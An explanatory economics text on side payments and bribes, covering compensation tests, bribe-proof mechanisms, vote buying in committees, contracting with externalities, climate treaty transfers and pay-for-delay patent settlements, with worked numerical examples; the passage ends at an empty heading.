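Suppose the town has to decide whether to close the beach road for a weekly market. The market would be worth $70 to Alice and would cost Bob $20 and the café owner $30. Closing the road is efficient because it produces a net gain of $20. If Alice pays Bob $25 and the café owner $35, she keeps $10 and they gain $5 each. If she pays nothing, she gains $70 and they lose $50 between them. The net gain is the same either way, but closing the road is a Pareto improvement only with the payments.

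The second meets a weaker standard, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that a change meets this standard if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. He thought economists could recommend the repeal, but that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question.

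Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, agreed that no general principle settles who deserves compensation. But he observed that reformers had usually not paid it, and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" as a result. He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensating the losers, and to count what the plan would cost, since a tax that pays for compensation can reduce production.

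A reform and its reversal can also both pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose that before a reform, Adam has two loaves of bread and Eve has one jar of jam. After it, Adam has one loaf and Eve has two jars. Each would rather have a loaf and a jar than two of the same thing. The reform passes the test because Eve could give Adam a jar, which would make him better off than before and leave her with one jar, as she had at the start. Undoing the reform also passes, because Adam would have two loaves again and could give one to Eve, who would prefer a loaf and a jar to her two jars.

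This can't happen with transferable utility, because a change either raises the sum of values or doesn't. Feldman adds that money gains and losses also add up consistently if the change doesn't affect relative prices, as cost-benefit studies usually assume.

### Paying a rival not to bid

To find the efficient decision, a group has to learn its members' values, but members may lie about them. A second-price auction solves this problem for the sale of a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. Honesty is also a dominant strategy under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments.

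Suppose a second-hand fryer is worth $100 to Alice and $60 to Bob. If both bid honestly, Alice wins, pays $60 and gains $40, while Bob gains nothing. If Bob bids zero, Alice gets the fryer for free and gains $100. His zero bid is worth $60 to her and costs him nothing, so both would accept any payment from Alice to Bob between $0 and $60. The fryer still goes to the person who values it most, but the seller loses $60.

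Bob might also pay Alice to bid zero. He would gain $60 and she would give up $40, so a payment between those amounts would leave both better off. The fryer would then go to the person who values it less, and the combined gain of Alice, Bob and the seller would fall from $100 to $60. Alice could outdo this deal with an offer of her own, but Bob's deal might go ahead if only he can make offers.

A reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, makes both deals less attractive. With a reserve of $50, Alice would save only $10 by keeping Bob out. Bob would gain only $10 by keeping Alice out, too little to compensate her for the $40 she would give up.

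### Rules that no bribe can change

Schummer asked which rules are safe from this kind of deal. He calls a rule bribe-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting his own values, and nobody can pay someone else to misreport and leave both of them better off. Let uᵢ and uⱼ be two people's payoffs when i is honest, and let uᵢ′ and uⱼ′ be their payoffs, judged by their true values, when i gives some false report. A bribe of b from j to i works if

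uᵢ′ + b > uᵢ and uⱼ′ − b > uⱼ.

As with any other side payment, such a b exists exactly when the false report raises the pair's combined payoff.

The definition rules out only the simplest deals, in which one person pays one other person to lie, though it assumes that the two trust each other to keep their promises. Very few rules still satisfy it. Schummer's main result for a finite list of outcomes assumes that people's possible valuations are connected, meaning that any valuation can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. It shows that under a bribe-proof rule, nobody's payoff can depend on what anyone else reports.

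To see why, suppose Bob's values change gradually until his report switches the outcome. At that point he is indifferent between the two outcomes. If Alice prefers one, she can pay him a few cents to report values that produce it. Bob's report might instead change only what Alice pays, as a losing bid does in the second-price auction. He is then indifferent between all the reports that leave his own result the same, so she can pay him a few cents for the one she likes best. The only way to prevent both deals is to make her payoff independent of his report.

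Schummer extends this to infinitely many outcomes if valuations can change smoothly. If it is also true that for any outcome and any valuation, another possible valuation favours that outcome more strongly over all the others, then a rule is bribe-proof only if it is constant, meaning that the group makes the same decision and the same payments whatever people report.

Useful bribe-proof rules exist when the range of possible valuations is narrower. In one of Schummer's examples, two people work in neighbouring offices. The first has a noisy air conditioner that always costs the second exactly $1 in annoyance, and the second has a quiet one. The rule lets each control their own machine, but the first has to pay the second $1 to switch on the noisy one. Neither can affect the other's payoff, so neither has a reason to bribe the other. This works only because everybody knows the cost of the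 noise. If the noise cost $2, and the machine were worth $1.50 to its owner, the neighbour could pay him 60 cents to report that he didn't want it on.

Schummer's other example is a median rule, which we can apply to a bus stop. Three neighbours live at 0, 40 and 100 metres along a street, and each loses $1 for every metre between home and the stop. The rule puts the stop at the middle one of the three reported addresses, which is 40 metres. The neighbour at 100 would gain $10 if the stop moved to 50, but the neighbour at 40 would lose $10, so no bribe could leave both better off.

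The protection disappears if the neighbour at 100 cares twice as much about distance, because the same move is then worth $20 to him. It also disappears if the stop can go only at 0 or 100. A middle neighbour who lives at 49 metres then prefers the stop at 0 by just $2, so the neighbour at 100 can easily pay him to report a different address.

Bribers also have to know something about each other's values. Suppose Alice promises Bob $20 for bidding zero whenever his value is $60. If the fryer were worthless to him, he could claim it was worth $60 and collect $20 for a bid he would have made anyway. Schummer uses this kind of cheating to explain an earlier result by Jacques Crémer. For decisions with two outcomes, Crémer found some Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms that pairs of people can't manipulate if they don't know each other's values. Groups of three can manipulate all of them, although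 two of the three can always cheat on the group's plan.

Designers often settle for partial protection against collusion. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) describes two common compromises. Designers may guard only against groups up to a certain size, or only against plans that help some members of a group without hurting any others. The second approach doesn't cover plans in which the members who gain compensate those who lose.

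Similar problems arise in blockchains, where users bid to have their transactions processed and can make side deals with the miner who processes them. *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2024) proves that no efficient mechanism can both resist such deals and give users and miners a reason to follow the rules. For a single bidder, *Incentive-Compatible Collusion-Resistance via Posted Prices* (2024) finds that the mechanisms that work are exactly those with a fixed price that is not too high.

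### What an offered bribe reveals

Alice could buy Bob's zero bid for pennies because they both knew he would lose the auction. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* (Eső and Schummer, 2002) studies two bidders who each know only their own value. One can offer the other money to bid zero. A small bribe suggests that the briber has a low value, so the other bidder expects to win the auction cheaply and rejects the bribe.

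Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In the equilibrium that Eső and Schummer find most plausible, the briber offers half her value, up to a limit of about $33. Below that limit, the other bidder can work out her value exactly from the offer. He accepts if his own value is at most one and a half times hers, because the bribe is then at least as much as he would gain by outbidding her.

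We can check that she has no reason to offer less. If her value is v and she makes the offer of someone with a nearby value s, the other bidder accepts with probability 1.5s/100 and she keeps v − s/2. Her average gain is

(1.5s/100)(v − s/2),

which is highest at s = v. A smaller bribe would save money but fail too often.

If Alice is the briber, she offers Bob about $33 for the fryer and he accepts. She gains $67 instead of the $40 she would get from honest bidding. If Bob is the briber, he offers $30. Alice infers that his value is $60, so she refuses and gains $40 in the auction. But if the fryer were worth only $80 to her, she would accept his $30, because the auction would bring her only $20, and the fryer would go to Bob even though she values it more.

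With these values, that happens one time in six. The loss is only about 3% of the value the auction would otherwise create, because the two bidders' values tend to be close in those cases. The seller loses much more, as her average revenue falls from about $33 to about $7.

Eső and Schummer find the same kind of waste when the bribe has a fixed size, such as the gift of a car. If the bribe is worth $30, bidders with values above about $37 offer it, and bidders with values below about $98 accept it. There is also an equilibrium with no bribes, but it requires strange beliefs. For example, a bidder who unexpectedly received an offer might have to believe that the fryer was worthless to the bidder who made it. They reject this equilibrium because someone with such a low value could only lose by paying the bribe.

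### Buying a vote for nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004, published in 2007) shows that bribing a committee can cost almost nothing. In its example, a property developer wants to buy a green space that three neighbours own together. The sale needs two votes out of three, and it would cost each neighbour $10 and earn the developer $5.

The developer promises each neighbour $10.01 if he votes yes and his vote is decisive, meaning that the sale would have failed without it. Each neighbour then faces these payoffs:

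| The other two votes | He votes no | He votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 0.01 |
| Both yes | −10 | −10 |

Voting yes is never worse and is sometimes better, so all three neighbours vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, because the sale would still pass two to one if any one of them voted no, so the developer owes nothing. She gains $5 and the neighbours lose $30, so total welfare falls by $25. If she adds a cent for every yes vote, voting yes becomes strictly better in every row, and she pays three cents in all.

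The sale fails the basic test for a side payment, and a single owner who stood to lose $10 would turn the developer down. Majority voting allows the sale because a neighbour's vote changes the outcome only in the middle row, where the promise covers his loss. In the bottom row, the other two votes cause his loss however he votes. The developer has turned the vote into a prisoner's dilemma. The neighbours can't escape by agreeing to vote no, because each would still do better by voting yes. Dal Bó proves that the method works for committees of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity.

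The promise works only if the neighbours believe it. If one of them votes no, the other two votes become decisive, and the developer owes $20.02 for a sale that earns her $5. A company that deals with one legislature after another might pay to protect its reputation, as Dal Bó suggests, but a developer who will never face these neighbours again has good reason not to pay.

Dal Bó also offers this result to explain why American interest groups spend so little on politics. He cites figures that put the benefits they receive at about 10,000 times what they spend. The figures fit his model, but they also fit the possibility that most political spending buys nothing and the groups get their benefits for other reasons.

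The outcome can be much better if one person decides and everyone affected can pay. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) study a decision-maker who receives competing offers and find that the decision is efficient when each bid reflects how much the bidder prefers one choice to another. If one official decided on the sale, the neighbours could together offer up to $30 to stop it, and the developer would offer at most $5. Dal Bó's voters are vulnerable because they share the decision and only one person is paying.

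### Raising the price of a vote

The scheme works only if the developer can pay a different amount for a decisive vote. If she can only offer a flat price for each yes vote, she has to make voting yes the dominant choice for two neighbours, which costs just over $20. If the ballot is secret, she sees only the result, but she can promise two neighbours just over $10 each if the sale goes through, which also costs just over $20. In both cases, a developer who gains $5 from the sale would give up. One who gains $25 would go ahead, and total welfare would still fall by $5.

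The neighbours can also protect themselves by changing the voting rule. If the sale needs a unanimous vote, every yes vote is decisive and the developer has to pay all three. Dal Bó considers a committee that can hold a secret vote on switching to unanimity after it hears the offers:

| Voting rule | Least the developer must pay |
|---|---|
| Public majority vote, with payment for decisive votes | Almost nothing |
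| Public majority vote, with a flat price per yes vote | $20 |
| Secret majority vote | $20 |
| Unanimity | $30 |
| Majority, but all three together can switch to unanimity | $10 |
| Majority, but any one neighbour can switch to unanimity | $30 |

In this example, giving every member the right to demand unanimity prevents every wasteful sale. In a real committee whose members disagree, that right would let each member block anything. Members could instead sign a contract under which anyone who votes yes pays those who vote no. Dal Bó suggests that political parties do something similar when they discipline their members.

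Secret voting doesn't always make elected representatives more expensive to capture. Suppose the three voters are legislators, and each would lose r by being voted out of office. With public votes, constituents punish only those who vote yes. The developer can offer each legislator r for a yes vote and another $10 if the vote is decisive. If all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so she pays 3r. Or she can buy two legislators for $10 + r each. With secret votes, constituents punish all three legislators if the sale passes, so she has to pay two of them $10 + r each. If r is $4, capture costs her $12 with public votes and $28 with secret ones. If r is $20 or more, the cost is the same.

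Dal Bó therefore recommends secret ballots for general elections, where voters answer to nobody, and public votes for legislatures with strong and well-informed constituents. Public votes also let constituents remove the members who took bribes and keep the others. Even with a secret ballot, if a voter can prove how he voted, for example with a photograph of his ballot, the developer can buy his vote as if it were public.

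Flat prices may protect a committee less than the table suggests. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) ask how cheaply a buyer can rule out any equilibrium where the committee might reject the proposal. Suppose each neighbour's loss is private and equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. The developer publicly offers all three the same price for a yes vote. If those with losses below v vote yes, a neighbour whose loss is exactly v expects his own yes vote to cost him

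v × 2(v/10)(1 − v/10),

which is his loss times the chance that exactly one of the others votes yes. This is never more than $2.96, so a slightly higher price wins every vote for about $8.89 in total. If she made offers to only two neighbours and the third voted no, each of the two would be decisive more often, and she might have to pay them $10 each.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff connect this to testimony that the union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes the others are cooperating has less reason to hold out for a large bribe.

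### Should voters be free to sell?

*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2012) examines the usual argument for a market in votes, which is that majority rule doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose a proposal is worth $2 each to two voters and costs a third $10. It passes by two votes to one, although it lowers total welfare by $6. If the third voter can buy one vote for $3, the proposal fails, and both he and the seller are better off than if it had passed.

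The voter who didn't sell, however, loses $2, and the trade didn't need his consent. If the proposal cost the buyer only $3, he could still buy a vote for $2.50, and the proposal would fail even though it would have raised total welfare by $1. A trade between two voters can therefore benefit both of them but reduce the group's total welfare.

A ban on vote buying prevents both trades, so it doesn't guarantee efficient decisions. *Vote Buying I*, a study of elections with competing parties, finds that the result can be efficient or inefficient with vote buying, with campaign promises alone, and with neither, because none of these systems fully reflects voters' preferences. The case for a ban is stronger when a single outsider is buying votes, as in Dal Bó's example. The ban must cover offers as well as payments, because the developer who buys the green never pays anything.

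## Buy cooperation from several weaker players

The developer in Dal Bó's example could buy the green for almost nothing because three neighbours shared the decision. In other cases, a payer does worse with several recipients than with one. Jackson and Wilkie showed that promises are harder to cancel with three or more players, but the payer can do worse even if nobody cancels one.

### The last one to sign

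Suppose a concert promoter will give Alice $100 if all four other sellers leave the beach for an evening. Each of them would lose $10, so the deal creates a gain of $60. Alice signs them up one at a time, pays each on signing and can't get her money back. Once three have signed, their payments no longer affect what she is willing to pay the fourth. She would pay him up to $100, and splitting the remaining $90 gain equally gives him $55, including $10 to cover his loss.

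The other payments follow by working backwards:

| Seller | What Alice expects to keep once he has signed | Gain left to split | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | $100 | $90 | $55 |
| Third | $45 | $35 | $27.50 |
| Second | $17.50 | $7.50 | $13.75 |
| First | $3.75 | None | No deal |

Alice foresees this, so she never approaches the first seller. With only three sellers to move, she would go ahead but keep just $3.75 of a $70 gain.

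Alice can avoid the trap with contracts that lapse unless all four sellers sign. If she can also make final offers, $10 each is enough, because anyone who refuses ends the deal for everyone and gains nothing. If the sellers can bargain, each still has a veto, and an equal split among Alice and the four sellers would leave her with $12. A spare seller would help her more, because if the promoter needed only four of five sellers to leave, she could replace anyone who asked for too much.

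### When one acceptance changes the next price

Recipients' choices can also affect one another directly. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies one payer who makes offers to several such recipients. When the offers are public, the result depends on how one recipient's acceptance affects those who refuse.

Suppose a water company pays two farms to stop growing vegetables beside a reservoir. Each farm earns $10,000 a year. They sell in the same local market, so if one closes, the other earns $16,000. Each closure is worth $18,000 to the company. All figures in the table are in thousands of dollars:

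| Farms that close | Value to the company | Payments needed | Company keeps | Earnings of open farms | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| One | 18 | 10 | **8** | 16 | 34 |
| Both | 36 | 32 | 4 | 0 | **36** |

A single farm will close for $10,000. To close both, the company has to pay each $16,000, because either farm would earn that much by staying open while the other closed. The company therefore pays only one farm to close, although closing both is efficient. Both farms may also turn down $10,000 at first, since each would rather be the one that stays open.

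The company could threaten to pay neither farm unless both agreed to close. A farm that refused would then earn only $10,000, so the company could close both for $20,000 and keep $16,000. But if one farm refused, the company would still gain $8,000 by paying the other to close. A farmer who expects the company to do that has a good reason to refuse. The threat is even harder to believe with a hundred farms, because one refusal would make the company give up ninety-nine profitable deals.

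Now suppose the farms share the cost of a packing shed, so that if one closes, the other earns only $4,000. Each closure is worth $8,000 to the company:

| Farms that close | Value to the company | Payments needed | Company keeps | Earnings of open farms | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | **20** |
| One | 8 | 10 | −2 | 4 | 12 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | **8** | 0 | 16 |

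A farmer who expects the other to accept will close for $4,000, so the company can get both to close for $8,000. Each farmer ends up $6,000 worse off than before, and total welfare falls by $4,000.

The farmers could avoid this outcome by both refusing, which is also an equilibrium. But the company can rule out joint refusal by offering one farmer slightly more than $10,000 and the other slightly more than $4,000. The first will accept regardless of what the second does. The second then does best by accepting too, and the company still keeps almost $2,000.

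Segal's general result has the same pattern. The payer buys too little cooperation if those who refuse gain from others' acceptance, and too much if they lose from it. If others' acceptance doesn't affect those who refuse, the payer buys the efficient amount.

### Why the best payments are hard to find

Even a payer who knows everyone's payoffs may be unable to work out her best offers. With one follower, she can calculate a price for each cell of the payoff table. With two, each follower's best choice depends on the other's, so she must also know which equilibria they could reach under each set of payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that finding the best offers is NP-hard with as few as three players, even if the payer has only one action and chooses only the payments.

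The proof uses games in which paying doesn't help the leader. Each follower picks a point in a network. The followers have an equilibrium that is good for the leader only if the network contains two groups of points of a given size, with every point in one group connected to every point in the other. Finding such groups is NP-hard, so the difficulty lies in predicting what the followers can do together and remains even when the best payment is zero.

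The answer changes with the rules:

| Who can commit, and to what | Finding the leader's best offer |
|---|---|
| Two players, and only the leader commits | Easy |
| Three players, and only the leader commits | NP-hard |
| Three players commit in turn to definite actions | Easy |
| Three players commit in turn to mixtures of actions | NP-hard |
| Any number of players, and the leader sends private recommendations | Easy |

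When three players commit in turn, the leader can promise the third player a huge sum for hurting the second as badly as possible if the second departs from the leader's plan. If the threat works, the leader never has to pay. Sauerberg and Oesterheld leave open whether the problem stays easy with more than three players.

With private recommendations, the leader announces a lottery over outcomes, draws one in secret, tells each follower only his own part and pays him for playing it. Each follower must do at least as well by following the recommendation as by ignoring it, and a single linear program finds the best scheme that meets this condition. The program is easy to solve relative to the size of the payoff table, but the table grows quickly with the number of players. Twenty players with two actions each have over a million possible outcomes.

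### Why similar countries cannot buy each other's cooperation

Pollution treaties raise most of these problems at once, and no court can make a country sign. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) studied identical countries that each choose whether to cooperate. Those that sign a treaty do what is best for them as a group, while each of the others does what is best for itself.

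In a small version of the model, ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of $11 billion, and each cut is worth $3 billion to every country. No country acts alone, because it would lose $8 billion. If all ten acted, each would gain $19 billion. But only a treaty with four members is stable. Together they value each cut at $12 billion, so all four make the cut and gain $1 billion each. If one left, the other three would value a cut at only $9 billion and would stop cutting, so nobody leaves. If a fifth country joined, each member would gain $4 billion, but any of them could leave and gain $12 billion while the other four kept cutting.

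If each cut were worth only $1.2 billion to every country, a treaty would be worthwhile only if all ten signed, and all ten would. Each would then gain just $1 billion. Barrett finds that, in general, a treaty can sustain full cooperation among many countries only when the total gain from it is small.

Side payments don't solve this problem for identical countries. In a treaty with five members, each needs another $8 billion to stay, and none has a surplus to pay the others. If four members were committed to staying, they could afford to pay the fifth, since its cut is worth $12 billion to them and costs it a net $8 billion. Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1993 that such commitments can enlarge an agreement. Without these commitments, every country would rather receive the payment than help fund it.

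### Rich countries that pay poor ones

In *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Barrett argued that payments can achieve far more when countries differ sharply. Sælen's *Side-payments* describes Barrett's model, in which rich and poor countries each choose whether to pollute or abate. Both the costs and the benefits of abating are larger for the rich countries.

We can add twenty poor countries to the ten above to see how this works. A cut costs a poor country $10 billion and, to keep the sums simple, brings it no benefit. The argument then has four steps:

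1. Without payments, poor countries never sign, and four rich ones form the same treaty as before.
2. Those four value a poor country's cut at $12 billion, and it costs $10 billion, so they can afford to pay for it.
3. They pay all twenty poor countries, at a cost of $50 billion per donor. Each donor gets $72 billion from the 24 cuts and ends with $11 billion, compared with $1 billion under the old treaty.
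4. If one donor left, the other three would value each cut at $9 billion. They would stop both paying and cutting, so the donor that left would end with nothing.

Total welfare rises from $76 billion to $476 billion, out of a possible $590 billion. The six rich countries outside the treaty do best, with $72 billion each.

These payments work because rich and poor countries can't swap roles. A poor country would never join a treaty without being paid, so rich countries can't wait for poor ones to act first, and a rich country can't pretend to be poor to collect a payment.

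However, Fujita (2006) found in *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"* that Barrett's solution requires a condition that usually doesn't hold. According to Sælen, Fujita showed that the equilibrium exists only in a very narrow range of cases and that Barrett's own numerical example is not an equilibrium.

The small version above is fragile too. Suppose cuts cost poor countries $8 billion instead of $10 billion. Three donors would now keep paying if the fourth left. The fourth leaves because it would get $60 billion outside the treaty, compared with $21 billion inside. The remaining three still pay the poor countries but stop making cuts of their own. Total welfare is $440 billion, less than when cuts cost $10 billion.

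### Different costs and different damages

Countries can differ in what it costs them to cut emissions or in how much the pollution hurts them. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, treat these two differences separately in a model where countries also choose how much to cut. Cutting emissions by a costs a country ca²/2, and each unit of pollution causes it damage m.

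We can test whether payments could hold an agreement together without first deciding how to divide the gain. For each member, the test calculates the difference between its payoff inside the agreement and what it would get by leaving on its own. If these differences add up to more than zero, the members that gain from staying can compensate those that lose. For the agreement to be stable, the same sum must also not be positive when recalculated for an agreement with one more member.

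With identical countries, no more than three can form a stable agreement. Suppose c and m are both 1. In a group of four, each member cuts pollution by 4 units, at a cost of 8. If one country leaves, it cuts by only 1 unit and saves 7.5. The other three reduce their cuts from 4 units to 3, so total pollution rises by 6 units, including the 3 added by the country that left. That country suffers extra damage of 6, so it gains 1.5 by leaving. In a group of three, the saving and the extra damage are both 4, so a member has no reason to leave.

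Payments don't enlarge the agreement if countries differ only in their costs. With n members, the test then always depends on the sign of

n² − 4n + 3,

which is negative for two members, zero for three and positive for more. Only a negative value passes, whatever the costs. Because Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge require a strict gain, they conclude that payments can support only a pair with one country of each type.

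Differences in damage have a much larger effect. Suppose that pollution hurts one country five times as much as each of the others, and that it alone pays them to join:

| Countries paid | Least each will accept | Total needed | Most the payer will give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 21.5 | **64.5** | **70.5** |
| 4 | 28 | 112 | 92 |

The payer can buy the cooperation of three countries but not four. Each country demands a higher payment as more join, because a larger agreement requires deeper cuts from every member and a country that leaves still benefits from the others' cuts. The water company had the same problem with farms that sold in one market.

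The payer can afford to pay more countries if pollution hurts it more. Under the paper's stability condition, its damage must be more than 4.24 times the others' to pay three countries, 6.74 times to pay four and 9.20 times to pay five. A table in the paper gives lower figures and implies that a ratio of 4 is enough for three. But at that ratio, the recipients would need 45 in total and the payer would give at most 43.5. Sælen notes that a published comment by Glanemann also alleges errors in this work.

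When two countries pay instead of one, they must care even more relative to the others. With two payers, an agreement of four countries requires a ratio above 7.87, and an agreement of five requires 18.16. Each payer is tempted to let the other pay. With three or more payers, this temptation is strong enough to prevent any agreement of four or more countries from holding. A large agreement therefore needs one or two countries that care far more than the rest.

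In *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, Finus and McGinty (2015) let countries' benefits and costs differ in any combination, and also find that asymmetry can help an agreement succeed. But when countries are nearly identical, the prospect of a payment can make the largest stable agreement smaller, according to earlier work cited by Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge.

### Climate clubs

Real countries differ in many ways at once, which makes exact solutions hard to find, so Sælen simulated climate clubs using data on the emissions, wealth and vulnerability of 168 countries, treating the European Union as one actor. Each club member spends 1% of its GDP on cutting emissions. One or more "enthusiastic" founders start the club and then look for other countries they can pay to join.

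A country joins if its cuts are worth more to the payers than its net cost of joining. It receives just enough to cover that cost. The club grows until no such deal is left, and then the founders leave if they are worse off than with no club.

The table shows the share of world emissions that the club ends up covering. The benefit-cost ratio is the benefit the world would get from each dollar spent if every country joined. A dash means the club collapses.

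| Founders | Ratio 2, only founders pay | Ratio 2, all members pay | Ratio 3, only founders pay | Ratio 3, all members pay, but only to poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | – | 48% | 47% |
| United States | – | – | 67% | 74% |
| US and EU | – | 95% | 87% | 92% |
| China, US and EU | 85% | 95% | 95% | 92% |

At a ratio of 2, China, the US and the EU pay $115 billion a year to bring in 85 other actors. Russia receives the largest payment, $19 billion. Japan stays out because it would need $48 billion and produces only 3% of emissions. At a ratio of 3, if all members can pay and any actor can be paid, every club in the table grows to cover almost all emissions.

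In some of those deals, poorer countries would pay richer ones. A club started by China, for example, would pay the EU $134 billion. If payments could go only to poorer countries, China's club would cover less than half of emissions.

Differences between countries matter here too. The lowest ratio at which any of the clubs works is 1.8, but it would be 34 if all countries had the same wealth, emissions and vulnerability.

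These results probably overstate what payments can do. The founders compare the club only with having no club, so they never leave to benefit from the others' efforts, as the members in Barrett's model would. The simulations also assume that members don't argue about how to share the payments and that everyone keeps their promises.

### Promises between states

It is hard to rely on promises that no court can enforce. In *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025), Ethan Kapstein asks when states can believe each other's offers. According to Princeton SPIA's summary, *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results?*, the two sides must want different things from the agreement, and the payment must cost little and cause little political damage. Payments are less likely to work if countries can benefit from an agreement without joining it, or if either government lacks credibility.

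Kapstein also expects states to need a stream of payments, because a country paid in full at the start has less reason to stay. He concludes that the payments are more likely to be small than large. This is a problem for Sælen's clubs, which need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars every year. Rich countries have already given poorer ones billions less for climate action than they promised.

Paying in stages protects the donor better than the recipient. Sælen reports an argument by Michael Finus that a recipient that cheats loses its future payments, whereas a donor that cheats saves money and can also increase its own emissions. Donors could reassure recipients by putting the money into a shared fund that pays out once recipients have cut their emissions, as in escrow.

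*Financial Transfers*, a study of climate agreements as repeated games, finds that whenever agreements that pay for results achieve cooperation, they do so with the smallest possible transfers. If countries can commit funds in advance, the best arrangement is for those that gain the most from cooperation to promise results-based payments to those that gain the least.

A donor's promise is also easier to believe if paying serves its own interests. Edenhofer, Kalkuhl and Stern (2025), in *How to Scale Up Effective International Climate Finance by the EU?*, calculate what donors gain by paying poorer countries to use less fossil fuel. Besides reducing climate damage, the payments lower the price of the fuel donors import, and this benefit doesn't depend on a worldwide agreement.

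States also buy cooperation in war. *Buying Allies* uses declassified records and interviews to show how governments recruited partners for conflicts from Korea to Afghanistan by subsidising their deployments or making political side deals. Some recipients couldn't afford to send troops without help. Others had bargaining power because the coalition's leading countries considered them critical to it, and a third group saw the war as a chance to ask for something in return.

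## Check who outside the deal pays for it

A climate treaty benefits countries that never sign it. Other deals harm people outside them, such as voters when a lobbyist buys their legislators' votes. The test for a price both sides can accept misses this harm because it counts only the players' own payoffs.

### Paying a rival to stay away

Suppose one firm sells in a town and a second is about to enter. Neither has any costs, and if they sell Q units in total, the price is 12 − Q. If they compete by choosing quantities, each sells 4 units at a price of 4. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent sells 6 units at a price of 6.

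Customers also gain from trade, since many of them would have paid more than the price. With this demand, their total gain is half of Q².

| | Incumbent | Entrant | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete | 16 | 16 | 32 | **64** |
| The entrant stays out, before any payment | 36 | 0 | 18 | 54 |

The incumbent gains 20 if the entrant stays out, and the entrant loses 16, so any payment from 16 to 20 suits both. The deal raises the firms' combined profit from 32 to 36. But customers lose 14, so the firms and customers together lose 10. Jackson and Wilkie's quantity-setting firms harm their customers in the same way when they collude.

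The customers pay 2 more on each of the 6 units they still buy, which costs them 12. They lose another 2 because they stop buying two units that were worth more to them than the old price.

In Coase's world without bargaining costs, the customers would prevent this deal. The incumbent can offer the entrant at most 20, and the entrant would earn 16 by competing, so the customers need to add only a little over 4 to persuade it to compete, much less than the 14 they would lose from the deal. In practice, thousands of customers would have to find each other and share the cost, and each would rather leave it to the others.

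Keeping a rival out can also save real resources. If entering costs the rival 12, the total is 52 under competition and 54 under monopoly. Paying the rival to stay out then raises the total by 2, although the customers still lose 14.

### Paying a generic drug maker to wait

Drug companies make deals like this over patents. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a cheap generic copy of a drug can ask for approval before the patent expires by stating that the patent is invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe it. The patent holder usually sues. Sometimes it then settles the lawsuit by paying the generic company to delay its launch. Lawyers call this a reverse payment, because the accused company would normally be the one to pay, and critics call it pay-for-delay.

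The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). Solvay held a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and sued companies that planned generic versions, including Actavis. They settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. Two other companies got $12 million and $60 million. The companies said the money was for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, argued that the services were worth little and that Solvay was paying for the delay.

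The Court illustrated the harm with the example of a patent that earns its owner an extra $50 million a year and has ten years left. If the owner loses the lawsuit, it loses $500 million, most of which goes to consumers through lower prices. If it pays the challenger to stay out, the two companies can divide the $500 million while consumers keep paying the higher prices.

The Court gave two reasons why paying off one challenger may not attract so many others that the patent holder can't afford to pay them all. Only the first challenger can win 180 days as the sole generic seller, which can be worth several hundred million dollars, so paying it off removes the rival with the most reason to fight. Later challengers have less to gain and usually have to wait about 30 months for approval if the patent holder sues.

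### What to compare the deal with

The judges disagreed about the baseline for measuring harm to consumers. Chief Justice Roberts, who dissented with two others, argued that a patent lets its owner exclude competitors, so paying a competitor to respect the patent takes away nothing that consumers were legally entitled to. He also warned that the ruling would discourage settlements. The five judges in the majority replied that nobody knew whether the patent was valid, and that the payment ended the lawsuit that would have decided this.

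The earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose a patent has ten years left, each year looks like the table above, and a court is equally likely to uphold the patent or strike it down. Ignore legal costs for now, and count money the same whenever it arrives:

| Outcome | Patent holder, before payment | Generic maker, before payment | Payments both accept | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
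| They go to trial (average) | 260 | 80 | – | 250 | **590** |
| Generic enters after 5 years | 260 | 80 | None needed | 250 | **590** |
| Generic enters after 8 years | 320 | 32 | 48 to 60 | 208 | 560 |
| Generic enters after 10 years | 360 | 0 | 80 to 100 | 180 | 540 |

Entry after eight years is three years later than buyers could expect on average from a trial, and the delay costs them 42. The companies could still say that they had brought competition forward, because entry comes two years before the patent expires.

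Companies can save legal costs by settling without a payment. If a trial would cost each company 10, both would rather agree on entry at any time between about 4.5 and 5.6 years from now than go to trial. The Court also said that companies can settle by choosing an entry date, without paying anyone to accept a later one.

### How courts judge the payments

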